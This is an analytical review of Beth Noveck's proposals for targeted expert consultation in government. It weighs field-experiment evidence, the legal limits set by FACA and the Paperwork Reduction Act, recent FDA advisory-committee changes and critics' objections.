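A field experiment on Wikipedia asked experts to read and criticise a document, which is closer to what agencies want from them. In 2016, Chen, Farzan and colleagues emailed 3,974 academic economists and asked them to comment on Wikipedia articles in their field (*Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, 2020). They randomly varied what the email said about the articles' readership, public acknowledgement, and whether the articles were likely to cite the economist's own work.

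*Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (2023), the version published in *Management Science*, reports that 45 per cent of the economists who opened the plainest email agreed to help, compared with 51 per cent when the email signalled that an article matched their expertise. But agreeing took only one click, and of the 1,603 economists who agreed across all versions of the email, only 512 went on to comment. None of the variations in the email had a significant effect on what people contributed.

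Economists tended to write better comments when the article closely matched their own research. Chen and colleagues measured the match by comparing the words in each article with those in the abstract of the economist's research, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). When the match was one standard deviation closer, comments tended to be about 18 per cent longer. Three trained student raters scored each comment, and they tended to give higher marks when the match was closer.

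This is encouraging for Noveck, but the researchers did not assign close and distant matches at random. Every economist received the most relevant articles the software could find, and some fit better than others. Somebody who works on a standard textbook topic may get a close match and also be used to explaining the subject to beginners, in which case the effect of teaching experience would be mistaken for an effect of the match. The researchers also did not issue an open call for comparison.

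They describe an earlier study with a clearer contrast, in which a program called SuggestBot recommended articles to existing Wikipedia editors based on their past edits. These suggestions produced nearly four times as many edits as random ones. This is direct evidence for matching people to tasks, though it concerns the number of edits, not their quality.

The economists also offer a partial answer to Noveck's question about willingness. Those whose papers had more readers were more likely to refuse, but tended to write more when they did comment. An agency that ranks people by reputation should therefore expect more refusals from the top of its list.

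### The test at the FDA

Governments could have learned the most from a trial GovLab planned with the FDA, because it was the only study here designed to measure whether expert-finding software improved a government's work. The FDA would use the Profiles software to choose reviewers for medical devices. Staff would get access in stages over six months, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison group. The researchers would record who sat on the review panels, how long it took to convene them and how long the reviews lasted. They would then track product recalls and reports of harm after approval.

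The timetable was tight. Convening a panel could take nine months, so some panels that began with the software might still have been incomplete when the comparison group received it too. Reviews took even longer, an average of 18.1 months for a device with no predecessor, according to GovLab. Recalls come later still, and there were only about 50 high-risk recalls a year in 2010 and 2011, so differences in safety would have taken years to show up. Longer approval times go with fewer reports of harm, so the researchers would also have had to check that quicker reviews didn't let through more dangerous devices.

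The planned trial also left out the public. Worries about conflicts of interest had already ruled out opening reviews to outsiders, so Profiles would search among government employees. The trial would have shown whether software works better than an official's usual contacts, which is useful to know, but it would have shown little about citizens.

In February 2016, a few months after the book came out, GovLab was still promising a launch later that year. GovLab's *FDA Profiles* describes the results in the future tense and lists no findings, and it is unclear whether the staggered rollout ever took place. Hope and Norris reported that in 2023 the agency still had no central source of expertise data, which could mean that the pilot failed, ran out of money or never started.

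### More replies, better replies, better decisions

Noveck's claim is easy to overstate because "targeting works" can mean that more people reply, that their replies are better, or that the agency makes a better decision. The strongest evidence, from Quizz and SuggestBot, is that more people reply. The evidence for better replies is weaker, since the quality gain per answer in Quizz was modest and the link to quality in the Wikipedia experiment may have other causes.

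Better replies don't necessarily improve a decision either. Officials may already know what the expert tells them, as examiners did in half the cases where they used a volunteer's document. They may also leave good advice unused. Chen and colleagues posted 1,097 of the economists' comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. By December 2019, more than three years later, editors had worked only 114 of them into the articles, though they were more likely to use the higher-rated ones.

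More replies can even burden an agency with few staff, because somebody has to read them. Noveck's case for government depends on better decisions, and only Peer-to-Patent provides evidence about those. Mitra-Kahn and Kim found no sign that additional documents from its volunteers changed which inventions received patents.

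## What legal and political objections does the proposal face?

In the book's sixth chapter, "Why Smarter Governance May Be Illegal", Noveck argues that two federal statutes stop officials from consulting people online in the way she proposes: the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 and the Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) of 1980. Her articles and the book's reviewers outline her case, which is stronger against the PRA than against FACA.

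### What the two laws require

FACA applies to any committee, panel or "similar group" that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice, unless all its members are federal employees. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the group cannot meet until the agency has filed a charter stating its purpose, its likely cost and how often it will meet. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. The agency has to announce meetings in advance, open them to the public and keep minutes, and a federal official must approve and attend each meeting. Most committees expire after two years unless renewed.

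An agency that wants to create an advisory committee on its own initiative must also show why it cannot get the advice in some other way, such as a public hearing (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*).

Congress passed the law because advisory committees had multiplied and outsiders could not see what they did. A 1972 House report, quoted in Moffitt's *Deliberate Participation* (2014), warned that special interest groups might use their seats "to promote their private concerns". The Senate's report that year raised concerns about hidden influence on officials.

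The PRA has a different purpose, to spare people pointless forms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024), an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people outside the federal government, even if answering is voluntary. The agency must publish its plan and take comments for 60 days, then submit a formal request and allow another 30 days of comments. The budget office has 60 days to decide. By official estimates, the federal paperwork burden that worried Congress came to 10.34 billion hours in the 2022 financial year.

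### How much of the proposal is illegal?

In the Good Authority interview, Noveck called both laws commendable for their time but said they now make it "practically impossible" to use the internet to bring more diverse expertise into decisions. In Forbes in 2016, she went further and said the laws make it illegal for wider networks of people to convene and help solve public problems.

"Illegal" is too strong. FACA lets an agency convene nearly anyone if it follows the procedure, and nothing in the statute says that members must sit in the same room. The government's rules for applying it also exempt groups whose members give advice individually or only exchange facts. On a plain reading, the outcome depends on what exactly the agency does:

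| What a federal agency does | Does FACA apply? | Does the PRA apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the same questions to nine outside engineers | Not if each gives individual advice | No |
| Emails the same questions to fifty outside engineers | Not if each gives individual advice | Yes |
| Asks the public for ideas on social media | Probably not | Generally not |
| Brings twelve outsiders together online to agree a recommendation | Yes | Only if it also puts the same questions to ten or more of them |
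| Searches its own staff for a colleague to consult | No | No |

The PRA therefore restricts open calls less than targeted requests. An agency can appeal to the whole country on social media without approval, but it needs approval to send a short list of questions to fifty well-chosen engineers. This difference is hard to defend as a way of saving people's time, and it supports Noveck's complaint.

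The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) mostly doesn't restrict one-to-one matching. It becomes an obstacle when outsiders work together on a recommendation, which is the more ambitious part of Noveck's plan. The continuous consultation she wants is hard to reconcile with rules that require meetings to have advance notice, an agenda and an official in attendance.

Neither law applies to how cities and states run their own affairs, so a mayor can write to cyclists and cab drivers about bicycle lanes without federal approval.

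*When Everyone Is an Expert* (Goldsmith, 2016), a review for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, best illustrates how the PRA can hinder agencies. Goldsmith recalls chairing the federal body that runs AmeriCorps, a national service programme. He wanted to survey members as they left, both to guide grants and to help future volunteers choose a placement. The approval process delayed the survey by about a year and weakened it. The members had first-hand knowledge of the programme, and the agency already knew who they were, so it needed no software to find them.

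A similar survey might be approved faster today. The budget office can approve a group of similar, voluntary surveys in advance, and an agency can usually assume that one about its own services is approved if the office doesn't respond within five days. Goldsmith also says that the professionals who evaluated grants showed little enthusiasm for his idea, and no change to the Paperwork Reduction Act would have fixed that.

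Goldsmith is less reliable on FACA. He writes that it limited the groups that could advise agencies to "a narrow field of credentialed experts". The statute contains no such limit and calls for a balance of viewpoints. Under the government's guidance, agencies should consider people who are affected by an issue or interested in it as well as qualified to discuss it. Somebody who lives beside a wetland could sit on a committee about wetlands. If agencies fill their committees with professors, they do so mostly by choice, and repealing FACA would not change that.

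### Reforms and workarounds

Reviewers disagree about how much of the law Noveck wants to change. According to Canadian Government Executive, a magazine for public servants, the book says FACA must be eliminated. Engin says the book argues that the whole legislative framework may need rewriting. Boston Review describes a new legal framework that would start with a "high-level pronouncement in support of smarter governance", and some workarounds in case Congress leaves the two laws as they are.

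The existing rules leave agencies several ways to consult people. An agency can consult fewer than ten people, ask each person for individual advice, or get advance approval for a type of survey. These options would cover much of what Noveck calls targeting, since some questions need only a few people, but not the standing online networks she describes in Forbes.

Others have since proposed narrower changes to the PRA. Buck, writing for the Good Science Project, would raise the threshold from ten people to 1,000, which would free almost any targeted request from prior approval. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, would let approvals last longer and have reviewers concentrate on the few requests that matter most. Either proposal would help Noveck's plan without changing the rules against hidden influence.

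Canadian Government Executive also reports that the book describes departments using the statutes as an excuse to avoid the public. If so, legal reform would achieve less than Noveck hopes, because reluctant officials would find another excuse.

### What the rules protect against

The main argument for keeping the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) is that people who know a lot about something often have a stake in it. The engineer who best understands a new stent may well work for the company that makes it. Software that ranks people by knowledge will put that engineer near the top, and the agency would need some other way to discover who the engineer works for.

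According to GovLab, fears about conflicts of interest and undue influence stopped the FDA from opening medical device reviews to a wider range of outsiders. The agency hires its outside experts as temporary employees. This takes longer than emailing them, but it gives the agency a formal relationship with each reviewer and a chance to ask about financial interests.

The Obama White House shared the concern. In June 2010, while Noveck was running its Open Government Initiative, the president told agencies to stop appointing registered lobbyists to advisory committees.

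Noveck replies in the Good Authority interview that closed government makes lobbyists powerful. Officials rely on them, she says, because they offer authoritative-seeming advice and there is nobody else to ask. An official who could quickly find twenty independent engineers would need the industry's engineer less. This is a good argument for consulting more people, but a weaker one for consulting them without FACA's safeguards, because lobbyists can also fill in profiles and the public cannot see who was left out of an official's private search.

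FACA's safeguards are far from perfect. The coal industry dominated the National Coal Council, Noveck's example of capture, even though it was an official advisory committee. The Federation of American Scientists complains that committees fall short of federal transparency standards, such as reporting their costs accurately and putting their documents online. But these are reasons to enforce the rules better. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* reports that in March 2016 the House passed a bill to clarify members' ethics duties and strengthen the rules on access to committees' records. The bill would also have let the public suggest members, which Noveck could welcome.

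### Advisory committees since 2025

The second Trump administration has since shown how officials can get advice with fewer of these rules. The fullest account is Abrams (2026), *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that lobbies and sues on health and safety and openly opposes the changes. Its staff often testify at FDA committee meetings, so the group has an interest in keeping those meetings.

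Abrams reports that the Department of Health and Human Services had 273 advisory committees at the start of 2025 and closed 75 of them that year. Forty-nine of those were at the National Institutes of Health, and most of them assessed grant applications. The FDA closed four, including one set up in 2015 to hear from patients about medical devices. That committee was meant to collect the kind of lived experience Noveck values. The FDA's remaining committees met for 15 days in 2025, down from 41 the year before.

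The use of advisory committees began to decline much earlier. The FDA consulted its committees on 55 per cent of new drug approvals in 2010 and on only 6 per cent in 2021. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) did little to stop any of this. Congress wrote it partly to limit the number of committees, so an agency has to justify opening one but can often close it with little explanation.

The FDA began to convene what it called "expert panels" in place of committee meetings, and had held six by February 2026. At the panel on hormone treatment for the menopause, each expert gave a short talk, then the panellists held a discussion and a closed session. Members of the public could not testify, and the FDA recorded no statements about conflicts of interest. It later removed most of the boxed warnings from oestrogen products. Abrams quotes medical researchers who thought the FDA had picked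 panellists who already wanted the warnings gone.

Abrams says the panels do not comply with FACA. If his description is right, they did not follow its procedures, but it is less clear whether they had to. The statute's definition of an advisory committee includes the word "panel", though the name matters less than whether the agency set the group up to obtain advice or recommendations. The FDA could argue that the experts spoke as individuals, which the rules allow. The joint discussion, the closed session and the change in policy that followed all count against that argument. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, agency heads or courts often settle such questions case by case.

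These panels differ from Noveck's proposal, which calls for a wide range of people and continuing public involvement. But as with targeting, officials chose whom to ask and could act quickly. Without rules on balance and disclosure, the public cannot easily tell whether officials chose a panel for its knowledge or its opinions. A sensible reform would therefore relax the charter and meeting requirements for online groups while keeping the duties to balance viewpoints and publish records.

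### How reviewers received the book

Reviewers mostly liked the book, not counting the promotional praise on its own website. Goldsmith urges readers to take its recommendations seriously. He had sat on panels that judged research proposals on criminal justice, and came to think that the criminologists on them, though excellent, had missed what people with day-to-day experience could have told them. Engin found the case for change convincing and strongly recommended the book to scientists who work on computing and public policy. Both reviewers were already sympathetic, since Goldsmith had fought the PRA himself and Engin runs an initiative to promote the use of data in policy.

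Mayersohn, who reviewed the book for Boston Review, offers the most specific praise and most of the objections. He admires its intellectual modesty, because Noveck builds on existing programmes, her ideas can grow quickly or slowly, and she prefers experiments to central decision-making. He recommends the book to people who have been disappointed by grand promises. Her proposals are more modest about technology than about law, since by Mayersohn's account she would ideally like a sweeping revision of the rules on how government gathers knowledge.

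### Who gets asked?

Mayersohn worries first about inequality, because he thinks well-educated and affluent people would be more likely than disadvantaged people to take up new chances to offer their expertise.

Noveck responds by defining expertise broadly. This answers the charge that she values only professors, but it does not give a home carer the time to take part or a searchable record of their expertise. Still, the proposal should be compared with existing practice, in which lobbyists and professional advisers already have the advantage. Poorer people might also benefit from a better decision about a medical device or a tax form without having taken part in it. They lose more when the decision is about their own lives and nobody on the list of experts lives as they do.

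At the London event Freeguard describes, audience members raised the related concern that choosing whom to ask could narrow the range of people consulted. Noveck conceded the risk and said that more diversity would at least be a start. In her 2014 article on the FDA, she had written that expert networks "can only democratize" closed processes that keep using the same people, and cited European data showing that the same advisers serve on multiple scientific committees.

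The concession is right. World Bank staff mostly used SkillFinder to look up people they already knew, which suggests that the risk is real. Agencies could easily monitor it by counting how many of the people they consult are new advisers.

### A more capable state

Mayersohn also points out that a smarter state is good only if it mostly uses its abilities well. American conservatives often doubt that it will. In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science. Liberals have their own worries. Mayersohn suggests that the best recent example of government becoming smarter with private help is the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, for which the National Security Agency worked closely with technology companies. He also mentions the Bush administration's torture programmes, for which officials sought out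 senior psychologists with relevant expertise and got their advice.

Noveck only partly answers Mayersohn's point that citizens' help could make the government more dangerous. In her interview with GovInsider, she says that the Snowden revelations made the government look hypocritical and that trust has kept falling, so she treats surveillance there only as a reason why citizens are reluctant to help.

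In her Forbes article, Noveck imagines software that identifies people's expertise from their calendars, emails and documents, and she mentions privacy only in passing. A government with access to such a system could quickly find a hospital expert, but it could also find a dissident in much the same way. FACA offers little protection because it exempts committees that advise the CIA. Protection would have to come from limits on what the directory collects and who can search it.

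### Can better information settle a conflict?

In his last objection, Mayersohn asks whether smarter government can bring about major changes or merely makes decisions look legitimate when a power struggle has determined them. He says Noveck's project might be a case of "solutionism", the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for the belief that experts can engineer their way out of complex social problems, often by supplying the right information.

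This objection is fair for some of the book's examples. A better directory of criminologists would not have restored funding for prison classes. The objection is less fair for others, such as the helicopter dust problem, where everyone agreed on the goal but did not know how to reach it.

Noveck replies that her work starts the day after an election, but struggles over power continue inside agencies after that. Whoever controls an agency also controls which experts it hears from. The health department, for example, closed its 75 committees in the year after an election.

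In *Can AI save democracy?*, Alpert (2026) makes a similar objection to Noveck's later book, *Reboot*. He says she treats the crisis of democracy as a shortage of information and institutional capacity, when it is a crisis of trust. He compares this view with the hope that fact-checking would defeat Donald Trump. He argues that a better bus route chosen by an algorithm is "still a bus route nobody asked for", because legitimacy comes from citizens feeling that officials made a decision with them.

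Alpert does not discuss *Smart Citizens, Smarter State*, and only part of his criticism applies to it. His complaint about the diagnosis applies because the 2015 book also treats weak government largely as a failure to find and use knowledge. His complaint about participation applies much less, because Noveck wanted officials to decide "with citizens rather than for them", which is almost exactly his own standard. However, her proposal can meet that standard only for the people officials consult. If an agency consults fifty engineers about a bus route, the passengers may feel as excluded as if an algorithm had chosen it.

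Alpert also separates trust from performance too sharply. He blames decades of "optimisation" for hollowing out public services until citizens no longer feel they live in a proper democracy. If bad services can destroy trust, good ones may help restore it, which gives Noveck's approach some support.
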